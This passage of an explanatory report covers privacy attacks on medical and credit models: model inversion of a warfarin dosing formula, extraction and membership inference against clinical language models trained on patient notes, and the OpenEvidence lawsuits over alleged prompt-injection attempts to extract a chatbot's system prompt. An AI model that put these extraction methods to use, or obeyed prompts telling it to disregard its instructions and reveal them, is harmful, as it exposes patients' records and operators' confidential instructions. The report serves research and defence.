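| 100 | about 10⁴³ times | close to the attack on the ordinary model | fewer strokes and deaths, no clear change in bleeding |

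At an epsilon of 5 or less, the risk of a bad outcome under the private model was up to 1.26 times the risk under the standard dose. The private model helped patients only at an epsilon of 20 or more, which provides no useful privacy guarantee. A hospital that insisted on an epsilon of 5 or less would therefore have done better to give the standard dose, which uses no model and reveals nothing about anyone.

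These risks are simulated, and the noise affected only the start of treatment, before the dose had been corrected using INR readings. The benefit of the ordinary model was also uncertain, because randomised trials had not yet shown that genetic information improved warfarin treatment. The direction of the result is still plausible, because a wrong first dose of warfarin can cause harm within days.

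### A better private model is easier to invert

At an epsilon of 1, the attack's gain over the baseline fell from 22 points to 5, a reduction that differential privacy does not guarantee. The attack weakened because the noise blurred the relationship between the gene and the dose, which also made the model dose patients badly.

Wu, Fredrikson and colleagues (2015), in *Revisiting Differentially Private Regression*, confirmed this on the same data. They trained the regression first and then added noise directly to its finished coefficients, the numbers that multiply the inputs. For a model with *k* coefficients, the average size of the noise is

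noise = *k* × *S* / epsilon

where *S* is the most that replacing one patient's record could change the coefficients. Halving epsilon doubles the noise. Wu and colleagues kept *S* small by penalising large coefficients during training, so they needed much less noise for the same guarantee. Their models were accurate at an epsilon of 0.3, and one version was accurate at 0.1. In the same kind of simulated trial, they caused far fewer deaths, strokes and bleeds than the functional mechanism, especially at small epsilons.

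The attack also worked better on the new models. Wu and colleagues prove that less noise makes any such model easier to invert, but they leave open what this means for privacy. On McSherry's view, the effect is expected. At an epsilon of 0.1, joining the study adds almost no privacy risk for a patient, but the model still describes how VKORC1 affects the dose, and anyone can use that relationship to infer the marker from the dose.

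The accuracy that a private model has to match has changed little since. In October 2026, *Beyond Mean Absolute Error* reported that linear regression, properly tested on more than 1,000 patients, misses the stable dose by about 10 to 11 mg a week, as it did in the consortium's original study. The paper's own models missed by about 8 to 8.6 mg. Errors this large leave some room for noise, because independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. Noise a third as large as the existing error would increase the total by only about 5%.

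That would protect the patients in the training data with little clinical harm, but it wouldn't stop anyone from guessing a genotype. Where privacy and usefulness conflict this directly, Fredrikson and colleagues suggest restricting access to the model. The consortium's formula is already public, so that is no longer possible. But the attack also needs the patient's stable dose, so keeping prescriptions confidential protects people whether or not their records were in the training data.

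## Patient records memorised by clinical language and health-record models

The warfarin formula had a few dozen parameters, far too few to store anyone's record. Language models have billions, and developers now train them on doctors' notes so that they can summarise charts, suggest diagnoses and draft letters. Some of these models can reproduce passages from individual patients' notes. How much an attacker can extract depends mostly on what they already know about the patient. In recent tests, knowing a patient's age, sex and occupation revealed almost nothing, but knowing the details on an appointment reminder was enough to extract real notes.

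### An early negative result

In *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021) asked whether a hospital could safely publish a model trained on notes that still contained names. They used MIMIC-III, a collection of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. Its curators had removed the patients' names, so the team inserted fake ones drawn from US census data. They then trained BERT, a language model that learns by filling in blanked-out words, on 1.2 million notes about 27,906 patients.

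The main attack gave BERT a sentence naming a patient, with the condition left blank, and ranked possible conditions by how well they fitted. The team scored each ranking by its AUC, here the chance that a condition the patient has ranks above one they don't have. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For the diagnosis codes in the patients' records, the attack scored 0.61, while ranking conditions by how common they are, without using the name, scored 0.93. Adding the patient's name to every sentence of the training notes raised the attack's score only to 0.62.

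Lehman and colleagues also generated text with a BERT model trained on patient records. When a generated sentence contained both a patient's name and a condition, the patient had that condition 23.5% of the time, compared with 12.2% for a version of BERT not trained on the records. They couldn't tell whether the model had memorised the records or had learned which conditions are common in intensive care.

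This was less reassuring than it seemed, because only about 0.3% of the sentences mentioned a patient's surname and BERT isn't designed to write text, which makes it hard to extract memorised passages. The team noted both limits and advised researchers to consider releasing only models trained on fully de-identified data, meaning records without the details that identify patients.

### Correct guesses that may not be leaks

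Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, tested EHRMamba2, a newer kind of model trained on MIMIC-IV, a later and larger set of de-identified hospital records. It works with codes for diagnoses, drugs and laboratory tests instead of sentences, and it can continue a patient's history from any point. The team removed any codes directly related to a sensitive condition, gave the model the start of each history and generated many continuations. They flagged a patient if more than 30% of the continuations contained the sensitive diagnosis.

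The team flagged nobody when it used demographic information alone. It then used the first 50 codes of each history, which would already tell an attacker a lot about the patient. With these, it flagged 202 patients for mental-health conditions, and 72% of those flags were correct, but it missed 89% of the patients who had such a condition. For infectious diseases, it flagged 23 patients, and 41% of those flags were correct.

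Some of the correct guesses were sound medical inferences. For one patient with a very low count of CD8 immune cells, the model predicted HIV, as a doctor might. For another, a 48-year-old with a history of falls, 31% of the continuations included alcohol abuse, though the record contained little evidence of it.

To tell memorisation from generalisation, the team changed a personal detail, such as the patient's age, and ran the model again. If the prediction holds for people of similar ages, the model is probably using a general pattern. If a small change makes the prediction disappear, the model may be recalling one person. In the two cases the team describes in detail, hepatitis C and alcohol abuse, the predictions held at nearby ages. The test can still miss memorisation, because a model might match a stored history by its unusual codes whatever age the attacker enters.

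Comparing patients in the training data with patients outside it, as the warfarin study did, is more reliable. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) calls for the same comparison for language models, because they can reproduce text that wasn't in their training data.

### What an appointment reminder can reveal

In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) further trained Qwen3.5-9B, an openly available language model, on 378,035 notes from 192 small family practices in the United States, with the names left in. All 26,948 patients had at least one of six sensitive diagnoses: depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder, bipolar disorder, abortion or HIV.

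For each diagnosis, the team chose 200 patients from the training data and 200 from outside it, matched by age, sex and number of notes. About half of each group had the diagnosis. The team then prompted the model to write a note about each patient, starting from different amounts of information, and used another model, GPT-5, to judge whether the note disclosed the diagnosis. Subtracting the published differences from the scores for training patients gives the scores for outsiders:

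| What the attacker knows | Average AUC, patients in the training data | Average AUC, matched outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, marital status, job, number of children | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| The same, plus name | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| The same, plus name and some medicines | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Name, date of birth, latest visit date, doctor, practice location | 0.74 | 0.52 |

The last row describes what billing staff, a relative or anyone holding an appointment reminder might know. These details were almost useless for patients outside the training data, so nearly all of the attack's success came from the patient's presence in that data. Scores were highest for abortion (0.91) and HIV (0.82), and lowest for depression (0.58) and anxiety (0.67), the two most common diagnoses in the training data. This fits the broader finding in *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models*,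 a review of medical models, that these models memorise rare and unusual text far more readily than common text.

With the same appointment details, 96% of the generated notes contained a passage of at least 30 tokens (words or word fragments) copied word for word from the patient's own notes. These generated notes drew on 2.8 of the patient's notes on average, although the prompt described only one visit. However, 36% of the copied text was template language, such as a standard list of symptoms that the patient doesn't have, and 45% of the copied passages also appeared in other patients' notes. Counting copied text alone therefore overstates the harm.

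The claim that the model was almost always right when it disclosed HIV may not hold across the training data, where 1% of patients had HIV, compared with nearly half in the test. If the model identified half of the people with HIV and wrongly attributed it to 1% of everyone else, then among 10,000 patients, 99 of whom have HIV, it would correctly attribute HIV to about 50 people and wrongly attribute it to about 99 others. The test included only about 110 training patients without HIV, too few to rule out an error rate of 1%.

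Ronaghi and colleagues present their results as evidence that serious leakage can happen, and don't claim to estimate how common it is. They chose patients with sensitive diagnoses, kept identifying details in the notes and tested a model that hadn't been trained as a chatbot. Such training might make a model less likely to continue a note.

### Models adapted to one hospital's records

Hospitals often fine-tune a general model, training it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular task. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, fine-tuned models on 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System to help with diagnosis. The models improved at this task but also regenerated 3,192 pieces of legally protected information from the training records. The team read 200 outputs and found 98 cases of other potentially sensitive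 details, such as family relationships and treatments. The tester had to supply the beginning of a record, so this attack suits someone who already has part of it.

Language models can memorise names that appear only in their training inputs. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, trained models to write follow-up plans from 26,306 German discharge summaries, where the names appeared in the summaries but not in the plans. They then gave each model the 50 tokens before a name and the name's first letter. The smallest Llama model completed 91 names correctly, compared with 25 before fine-tuning, but both totals included only 15 different names. The largest model, Gemma 3 12B, completed 70 names after fine-tuning and 90 before it. A tester who checked only the fine-tuned model would have counted all 70 as leaks,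 although many were probably common names that the original model could already guess.

### Working out whether a patient was in the data

Membership inference requires the attacker to have the record already, or most of it. Nemecek, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, tried it on Llemr, which answers questions about patients' records. They measured the model's loss, which is low when the model finds a text unsurprising:

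loss = average of −ln(*p*) over the tokens in the answer

Here *p* is the probability the model gave each token. A token with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one with a probability of 0.1 adds 2.30. The average loss was 1.962 for 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from the training data and 2.216 for 10,000 pairs the model had never seen. Those averages correspond to typical token probabilities of about 14% and 11%.

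The attacker picks a cutoff and assumes that anything with a lower loss was in the training data. But the losses vary far more within each group than between the two averages. With a cutoff that wrongly flags 1% of outsiders, the attack catches only 1.46% of members:

| Records tested | Members flagged | Outsiders flagged | Chance that a flagged record is a member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 members, 10,000 outsiders | 146 | 100 | 59% |
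| 100 members, 9,900 outsiders | 1 or 2 | 99 | about 1.5% |

The second row is closer to the case of an attacker with no particular reason to think a given person was in the data. The overall AUC was 0.54 and did not change when the team reworded the questions and answers.

Some patients are far more exposed than the average patient. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) examined diagnostic models trained on seven medical data sets, including scans, heart traces and emergency records. For each data set, the researchers trained 200 models on random subsets of the patients, then measured how differently the models treated each record depending on whether they had trained on it. Attacks that tried to tell whether a patient's record was in the training data did little better than guessing for most patients, but were almost always right for a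 few.

Larger models exposed more people. On a set of skin photographs, the attack reached an AUC of at least 0.95 for about one patient in ten with one of the largest models compared, and for none with the smallest. Risk also varied between groups. In the emergency records, patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, appeared 126% more often among the most exposed 1% of records than in the data as a whole. Black patients appeared 31% more often and cancer patients 18% more often.

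Knowing that a patient's record was in the training data reveals most when the model is specialised, such as one trained only on cancer patients. Specialist models also tend to be trained on fewer patients, and small hospital cohorts often lead to more memorisation, as *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) notes.

### When a model is personal data in Europe

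The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, addressed trained models in Opinion 28/2024, published in December 2024. The Board rejected the idea that a model trained on personal data is automatically anonymous. To count as anonymous, a model has to meet two conditions:

- The likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model is insignificant.
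- The likelihood that someone could obtain such data by querying the model, deliberately or by accident, is also insignificant.

Regulators judge this case by case, considering every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Hamburg's regulator had argued a few months earlier that large language models don't store personal data at all, because their parameters hold only fragments of words and the relationships between them. The Board's test depends on what someone can get out of a model, so experiments such as those above are directly relevant.

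The family-practice model would almost certainly fail this test, since it is common to have an appointment reminder. EHRMamba2 did much better, but its testers attacked it only through prompts. Those tests may be enough for a model that stays behind a hospital's login. If the developer publishes the parameters, attackers can examine them directly, and regulators would expect tests of such attacks.

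A model that isn't anonymous falls under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives health data extra protection. The hospital needs a legal basis for sharing the model. Patients' rights, such as erasure, may extend to it, although removing one person's data from a trained model is difficult. If someone steals the model, the hospital generally has 72 hours to notify its regulator, and it must also tell patients if the risk to them is high.

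### HIPAA, de-identification and a stolen model

The main US health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), applies to hospitals, insurers and the companies that handle identifiable records for them. It doesn't restrict de-identified data. HIPAA allows two methods of de-identification, according to *A survey of automatic de-identification of longitudinal clinical narratives* (2018). Safe Harbor requires the removal of 18 listed identifiers (*LLMs-in-the-Loop Part 2*, 2024). Under Expert Determination, a qualified person certifies that the remaining risk of identifying someone is acceptably low.

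Safe Harbor would have removed the patient's name, date of birth and exact visit date from the family-practice notes, three of the five details that made the attack work. Nobody has yet measured how much less the model would leak without those details. Removal is also imperfect in free text, where *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) reports identifiers missed by both the automatic systems and the reference answers used to grade them. Expert Determination suits a trained model better, because the expert can consider who will use the model and test what they could get out of it.

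HIPAA's rules don't define when a model's parameters count as protected information. In a proposed security rule published in January 2025, the US Department of Health and Human Services stated that HIPAA protects identifiable health information in training data and prediction models that a hospital holds. This statement leaves open how a hospital should decide whether a particular model contains such information. The clearest case of a model that does is one that reproduces a named patient's notes.

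If someone steals a model that has memorised patient records, HIPAA treats the theft as a breach unless the hospital can show a low probability that the information was compromised. The hospital has to consider how sensitive and identifiable the information is, who obtained it, whether they viewed it and how far it has reduced the risk. It must notify the affected patients within 60 days of discovering the breach. If 500 or more patients are affected, it must also notify the Department of Health and Human Services within that time. These duties don't apply if the hospital had properly encrypted the files and the thief didn't get the key.

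Deciding whom to notify is harder after the theft of a model than after the theft of a spreadsheet, because a hospital can't easily tell which patients' records a thief could extract from the model. The cautious choice is to notify everyone in the training data, which for the family-practice model would be nearly 27,000 people.

### Which defences follow

**Removing duplicates.** Doctors often copy text from one note into the next, so a model may see the same sentence about a patient many times. In the family-practice test, 37.5% of the copied passages that were both revealing and specific to one patient appeared in several of that patient's notes. Removing exact copies takes little computation but misses passages with small changes. *The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026) found that a near-copy can add up to 0.8 times as much to memorisation as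 an exact copy. Repetition also accounted for less than a quarter of the variation in how often the team could extract a name from the German discharge summaries.

The appointment attack works because the user can start a note about any patient and let the model continue it. A hospital could instead offer the model only through a tool that summarises charts the user has permission to open. Hiding token probabilities would block the membership test on Llemr but wouldn't stop the model from writing out a memorised passage.

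A useful test before release assumes attackers with different amounts of prior knowledge and compares patients in the training data with similar patients who are not in it. Developers can also plant canaries, random sequences that they add to the training data and later try to recover. *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* (2026) explains that recovering a random eight-digit number is strong evidence of memorisation, because general medical knowledge doesn't help a model guess it. Canaries can't show which real patients are exposed. That takes tests of individual patients like those of Knolle and colleagues, which involve training 200 copies of a model. This is feasible for their small networks but very expensive for a language model with billions of parameters.

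Someone with a copy of a model can query it without limits or logs, so a hospital that keeps the only copy of its model can still detect and stop an attack. Hospitals that want to train a model together often use federated learning, in which they keep their records and share only updates to the model's parameters. Those updates can also reveal text from the records. In experiments on radiology reports, *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning in Radiology Reports* recovered 27% to 75% of sentences when each update came from only a few reports. Larger batches make recovery harder, and differential privacy can limit it with some loss of accuracy. Even with these measures, the finished model needs testing because it can still have memorised patients' records.

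## The OpenEvidence lawsuits over a medical chatbot's hidden instructions

A chatbot can also disclose its system prompt, the hidden instructions that a company gives a language model before the user types. In 2025, OpenEvidence, an American company whose chatbot answers doctors' questions from published medical research, sued three competitors, Pathway Medical, Doximity and Veracity Health. It accused them of improperly extracting information from its chatbot, with the system prompt as the main target. All three cases ended without a trial. In the best-documented case, against Pathway, OpenEvidence had a log of someone asking for the instructions but cited no reply in which the chatbot disclosed them.

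### What a system prompt is, and why a chatbot may reveal it

A system prompt is text that sets the model's role, the subjects it covers, its tone and what it should refuse. The company's software joins this text to whatever the user types and sends both to the model. OpenEvidence's *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025), filed against Pathway, gives the example of a shop whose system prompt asks for the status of a given order number. If the user types "555", the model looks up order 555, but if the user types a new instruction instead, the model may follow it, which is called prompt injection.

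Companies train their models to prioritize the system prompt and keep it private, but unusual wording can sometimes defeat this training. Encryption doesn't solve the problem, because the model has to receive the instructions in readable form. A reply that looks like a system prompt may be made up, since language models readily produce plausible text. Someone trying to extract the real one would have to ask in several ways and check whether the same wording kept coming back.

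A stolen system prompt gives a competitor much less than a stolen model would. The competitor could paste the instructions into its own chatbot, but it wouldn't get OpenEvidence's parameters or its agreements with medical journals. The two sides disagreed about how much the instructions were worth. OpenEvidence described them as part of the "brain" behind its product and the result of years of testing. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Bloomberg Law that such prompts are a thin layer of instructions for customising an existing model (*Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit*, 2025). Some companies, including Anthropic, publish their system prompts. Outsiders can't judge whether OpenEvidence's prompt was unusually good, because the company didn't include the text in its complaint.

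### What OpenEvidence alleged

OpenEvidence offered the public two questions a week, answered by a model trained on less data. Health professionals who registered got unlimited questions and the company's best model. To register, they had to enter a National Provider Identifier (NPI), a ten-digit number that the US government assigns to healthcare providers.

According to OpenEvidence, Louis Mullie, Pathway's co-founder and chief medical officer, registered in September 2024 with the NPI of a real clinician in Florida. On 9 November he allegedly sent dozens of prompts designed to extract the chatbot's hidden instructions. Some attached the request to an ordinary question about a drug, some told the model to disregard earlier text, and others disguised the request as a medical question. OpenEvidence sent a letter in December demanding that Pathway stop, and alleged that someone at Pathway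 later tried to get access again.

The log of prompts is fairly strong evidence of what Mullie was trying to do, but the evidence that he succeeded is much weaker. OpenEvidence alleged this "on information and belief", the phrase lawyers use for something their client suspects but can't yet show, and pointed to how quickly Pathway's product had improved.

OpenEvidence then sued Doximity, a networking site for clinicians that has its own AI assistant, on 20 June 2025. It accused Doximity executives of impersonating physicians and attacking its chatbot for months, according to Bloomberg Law's *Medical AI Firm Says Competitor Hacked Prompts to Steal Secrets*. OpenEvidence sued Veracity the same month, alleging that Veracity had broken the terms of service to get information from the chatbot.

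### What the defendants answered

Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) didn't deny that Mullie had asked for the instructions. Pathway described a single 15-minute chat in which the chatbot kept replying that the question was outside its scope. It also said that Mullie, a Canadian doctor, had no NPI to enter and had registered under his real name and email address. Pathway added that OpenEvidence's own engineering lead had posed as a physician to try Pathway's product.

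Pathway argued that companies often test competitors' products this way, a practice called benchmarking. OpenEvidence accepted that benchmarking is normal, but likened it to a soft-drink company tasting a rival's drink, and prompt injection to sneaking into the factory for the recipe. The comparison is fair about the aim, because measuring the quality of the answers doesn't require the hidden instructions. It exaggerates the method, since Mullie typed questions into a box that OpenEvidence provided for them.

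Pathway also argued that anyone could have asked the same things without an account. This is only partly convincing, because under the limit OpenEvidence described, a member of the public would have needed four weeks to enter the eight prompts it quoted.

OpenEvidence also made several claims that didn't depend on the system prompt being a trade secret:

- **Computer fraud.** The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers people who access a computer without authorisation, or exceed their authorisation, and obtain information. Pathway relied on a 2022 ruling, *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, that public websites fall outside it. It also argued that the cost of blocking its accounts, which OpenEvidence put at well over $5,000, wasn't a loss that counted. That reading is narrow, because the Act's definition of loss includes the reasonable cost of responding to an offence.
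- **Breach of contract.** OpenEvidence's terms of use banned impersonation and attempts to get around its protections. Pathway replied that unregistered visitors never had to click to accept the terms, but Mullie had registered.
- **Copyright law.** The Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans breaking digital locks on copyrighted works. Pathway cited a 2024 recommendation from the US Copyright Office, which found that the ban didn't reach research using adversarial prompts.

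### How the cases ended

| Defendant | Court | Filed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathway | Massachusetts | February 2025 | OpenEvidence dropped the case in October 2025 |
| Doximity | Massachusetts | June 2025 | The companies settled in October 2026 |
| Veracity | Northern California | June 2025 | The companies reported a settlement in October 2025 |

Doximity announced in August 2025 that it was buying Pathway. OpenEvidence then dropped its case against Pathway "without prejudice", which left it free to sue again, and planned to pursue the same allegations against Doximity, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). A week later, OpenEvidence told the California court that it had settled with Veracity. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025) reported no terms.

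Doximity asked the judge to throw out the remaining case as an attempt to "stifle fair competition", according to Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al*. It also brought counterclaims for false advertising and defamation, which OpenEvidence called retaliation. The two sides were still arguing over discovery, when each must hand over evidence, when they reported a settlement in principle on 15 October 2026 (Manganis, 2026, *Medical AI Platforms Report Settlement Amid Discovery Battle*). Five days later, *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle* (Hughes, 2026) reported that the companies had settled.

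The settlement means there was no trial verdict on whether a system prompt can be a trade secret, or whether it is legal to use prompts to get a chatbot to reveal one.

### What a trade-secret claim has to show

Under the main federal law, the Defend Trade Secrets Act, information is a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because other people don't generally know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. Lenders rely on the same kind of protection for their credit-scoring formulas.

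OpenEvidence had a good argument on the first condition. It limited the prompt to a handful of employees, made staff sign confidentiality agreements and trained the model to refuse requests for it. The second condition is harder to meet if users can easily extract a chatbot's instructions. Grimmelmann called extracting system prompts a "competitive sport". Camilla Hrdy, a law professor at Rutgers, argued that a company can't release a chatbot that the public can easily question, ban reverse engineering and then call what the chatbot reveals a trade secret. If Mullie failed to extract the prompt, though, that would suggest it wasn't readily available.

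The owner must also identify the secret. Pathway objected that OpenEvidence had described its prompt only in general terms and hadn't shown it to the court even under seal, where the public couldn't read it. A company can fix this by filing the text under seal once a dispute begins.

Finally, the owner must show misappropriation, meaning that someone disclosed or used the secret without consent, or acquired it knowing, or with reason to know, that it was obtained by improper means. Under the Act, improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, inducing someone to break a duty of secrecy, and electronic espionage. They do not include independent discovery or reverse engineering (working out how a product operates by studying it).

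Mullie's prompts could fit either list. Studying a chatbot by asking it questions is close to reverse engineering, although Pathway's motion relied on benchmarking and public access instead. Fabio Marino, a trade-secrets lawyer, told Bloomberg Law that a user with legitimate access could argue that asking the right questions isn't misappropriation. Entering another person's NPI looks like misrepresentation, but a court would still have to decide whether the person got the secret through that false number or only got an account.

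Older cases show how much the method of obtaining information can matter. In 1970, a federal appeals court held in *DuPont v. Christopher* that photographing a half-built chemical plant from the air could be an improper means, although the photographer never trespassed. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, pointed out that anyone can now see such a site on Google Earth. In *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), which is closer to model extraction, a bot had collected millions of insurance quotes from a public website. A federal appeals court held that this could be improper even though anyone was free to request individual quotes. An attacker who sends a chatbot thousands of automated queries could face the same argument, but it is much harder to make about one 15-minute chat.

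Pathway's strongest argument was that nobody can misappropriate a secret they never obtained. The Act lets a court forbid "threatened" misappropriation, so repeated attempts might have justified an order to stop, but not damages for a copied product.

### The missing link in xAI's case

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had the opposite problem when it sued OpenAI over staff who had left to join it. Judge Rita Lin dismissed that case in February 2026, with a chance to amend it. xAI had alleged that its former employees took confidential material. But it "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI", she wrote, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026) reported that xAI hadn't alleged that OpenAI induced anyone to steal. Commercial litigator Sarah Tishler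 explained that xAI had to show that OpenAI actually received and used the secrets, as Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler Quoted in Ars Technica Article About xAI v. OpenAI Lawsuit* records.

xAI could describe people taking material but couldn't connect it to OpenAI. OpenEvidence could connect a Pathway executive to the attempt but couldn't show that he had taken anything. A claim needs both links, and in most cases of suspected model copying, the evidence for at least one of them sits on the defendant's computers.

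### How a hidden mark could prove copying

Watermarks and fingerprints can provide some of that evidence from outside. To watermark a model, the owner trains it to give chosen answers to a few unusual inputs and keeps the list secret. If a suspect model gives the same answers, it probably came from the original. This works best against someone who steals the model's files. If someone instead trains a new model on the original's answers, the training data may not include the unusual inputs. The owner would then have to spread a subtle pattern through ordinary answers, which is risky when those answers are diagnoses.

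A fingerprint requires no change to the model. The owner records inputs that the model already handles oddly, especially those it gets wrong, and checks whether the suspected copy handles them the same way. For example, the gallbladder-cancer classifier misclassified 12 of its 122 test images. Another model that gave the same wrong answers on those 12 images would look suspicious. But some scans are hard for every model, so the owner would also need to test models that it knows are independent.

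OpenEvidence could have marked its system prompt the way mapmakers add invented streets to catch copiers. The prompt could, for example, tell the model to answer any question about a made-up medical journal with a specific odd phrase. Doctors would have no reason to ask about that journal, so the mark would not affect their use of the chatbot. If a competitor's chatbot answered a question about the journal with the same phrase, someone had probably copied the prompt.

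Suppose the owner plants 20 such marks, and tests on unrelated chatbots show that each has a 5% chance of appearing by coincidence. A chatbot that copied nothing would show one on average. If the coincidences are independent, its chance of showing eight or more is about 1 in 350,000. But chatbots built on the same underlying model may respond in similar ways, so the owner should measure the coincidence rate on chatbots built on the same model as the suspect's.

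This kind of evidence would help most at the start of a case. US courts dismiss complaints whose alleged facts don't make wrongdoing plausible, and a plaintiff usually has to get past that stage before it can demand the other side's files. Eight matching marks would support the claim that the competitor both acquired and used the text. They wouldn't show how the competitor got it, which might have been from a former employee. The owner could give each account a slightly different set of marks, so that a copy would point to the account that extracted it.

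Marks would still not catch a competitor that rewrites the prompt's ideas in its own words. The owner also needs a dated record, ideally held by someone independent, to show that it planted the marks before the alleged copying. Any marks revealed in open court become useless in the next case.

### Are credential checks a useful defence?

An NPI is weak proof of identity because the US government publishes a searchable register of the numbers with providers' names. Checking that a number is in the register catches invented numbers but not borrowed ones. If both sides are right, Mullie's account combined his own name with a Florida clinician's number, and comparing that name with the one in the register would have exposed the mismatch.

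Better checks would send a code to a work address already on record or have the user log in through their hospital. These would stop most people using a borrowed identity, but not a real doctor who works for a competitor. The checks also have to work abroad. Mint's *What is OpenEvidence, the ‘ChatGPT for doctors’ valued at $15 billion* reports that OpenEvidence is rolling out a version in about 100 countries, where most doctors won't have an American identifier.

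Credential checks may also make copying easier if the company removes its query limit for anyone who passes. Copying the gallbladder classifier took 5,000 queries, which would take a member of the public 48 years at two questions a week but a verified user 50 days at 100 a day. A few dozen suspicious prompts are even harder to notice among the one million consultations that OpenEvidence (2026) said verified physicians held with its chatbot on a single day in March.

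The checks are still useful, mainly because they support other defences. They tie each account to a person, which makes query limits and account-specific marks more effective. They also help in court. A company can cite them as a reasonable secrecy measure, and it can prove that an intruder who got past them with someone else's number made a false statement.

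## Credit scores, the duty to explain them, and what explanations give away

OpenEvidence could choose to say nothing about how its chatbot worked, but EU and US law both require a lender that refuses someone credit to give reasons, and those reasons can be enough to copy its model. For the simplest models, one precise explanation reveals every decision the model would make. Credit bureaus, which score people using their own files, are harder to copy because outsiders can't choose the inputs. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, published the formula for its new score in 2026, so little about that score is still secret.

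### A phone contract costing €10 a month

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract that would have cost €10 a month. The customer, called CK in the court papers, had failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which sells assessments of whether people are likely to pay. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU), describes the dispute that followed.

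The GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a fully automated decision significantly affects them. Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give this information to a woman identified as CK. The company went to court, arguing that its method was a trade secret, and lost in 2019. It still told CK nothing more, and the city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that she already had enough information.

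What she had was hard to believe. Dun & Bradstreet had told her that it gave certain social and demographic data equal weight, and the score it sent her showed very good credit. The assessment behind the refusal apparently rated her unable to afford €10 a month. A Vienna court appointed an expert, who listed what she would need:

- the personal data that Dun & Bradstreet had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
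- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that the company had given her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value, such as a band of ages

The expert also wanted a list of scores the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's. The formula would have given a copier the model itself, and the list would have helped the copier check it.

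The EU Court of Justice decided in 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, that producing a credit score counts as an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it, as the law firm Arthur Cox (2025) explains. In February 2025 it ruled that the person must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step achieves that. The Court suggested that telling the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result could be enough. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, and CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a Swiss legal commentary, recommends that method.

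A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person receives. The Court gave few rules for this decision, but it has to be proportionate and specific to the case, and it can't leave the person with nothing. The Court also ruled that the GDPR doesn't allow an Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

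Under the ruling, a lender can still argue for keeping its formula secret, but not for refusing to explain. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a consumer-law commentary, points out that the ruling gives consumers no direct right to the weights. Arthur Cox advises companies to prepare simple explanations in advance so they don't have to disclose the algorithm, which works only if those explanations reveal less than the formula does.

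### Reasons for refusal in the United States

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act also requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. Regulation B, which implements the Act, generally gives a lender 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of a refusal. The notice must either state the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Stating that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score isn't enough.

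But the lender doesn't have to state what would have changed the decision. Regulation B's official commentary lets a lender give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that it was too short, and suggests that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. Such a notice reveals little about the model. A refusal carries one bit of information, and choosing four reasons from 23 possible features adds at most about 13. A counterfactual that gives new values for all 23 features to three digits could carry up to about 230 bits.

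The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, stated in 2022 that a lender can't avoid the duty to give reasons for a refusal by using a model too complex to explain. The duty comes from the Act itself, so it doesn't depend on that guidance. CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule that took effect on 21 July 2026, narrows the regulation in three areas, none of which concerns the reasons for a refusal: policies that disadvantage a group without naming it, discouraging people from applying, and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, a critical analysis from a US consumer-law organisation, lists the same three as the major changes.

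### One explanation can reveal a whole model

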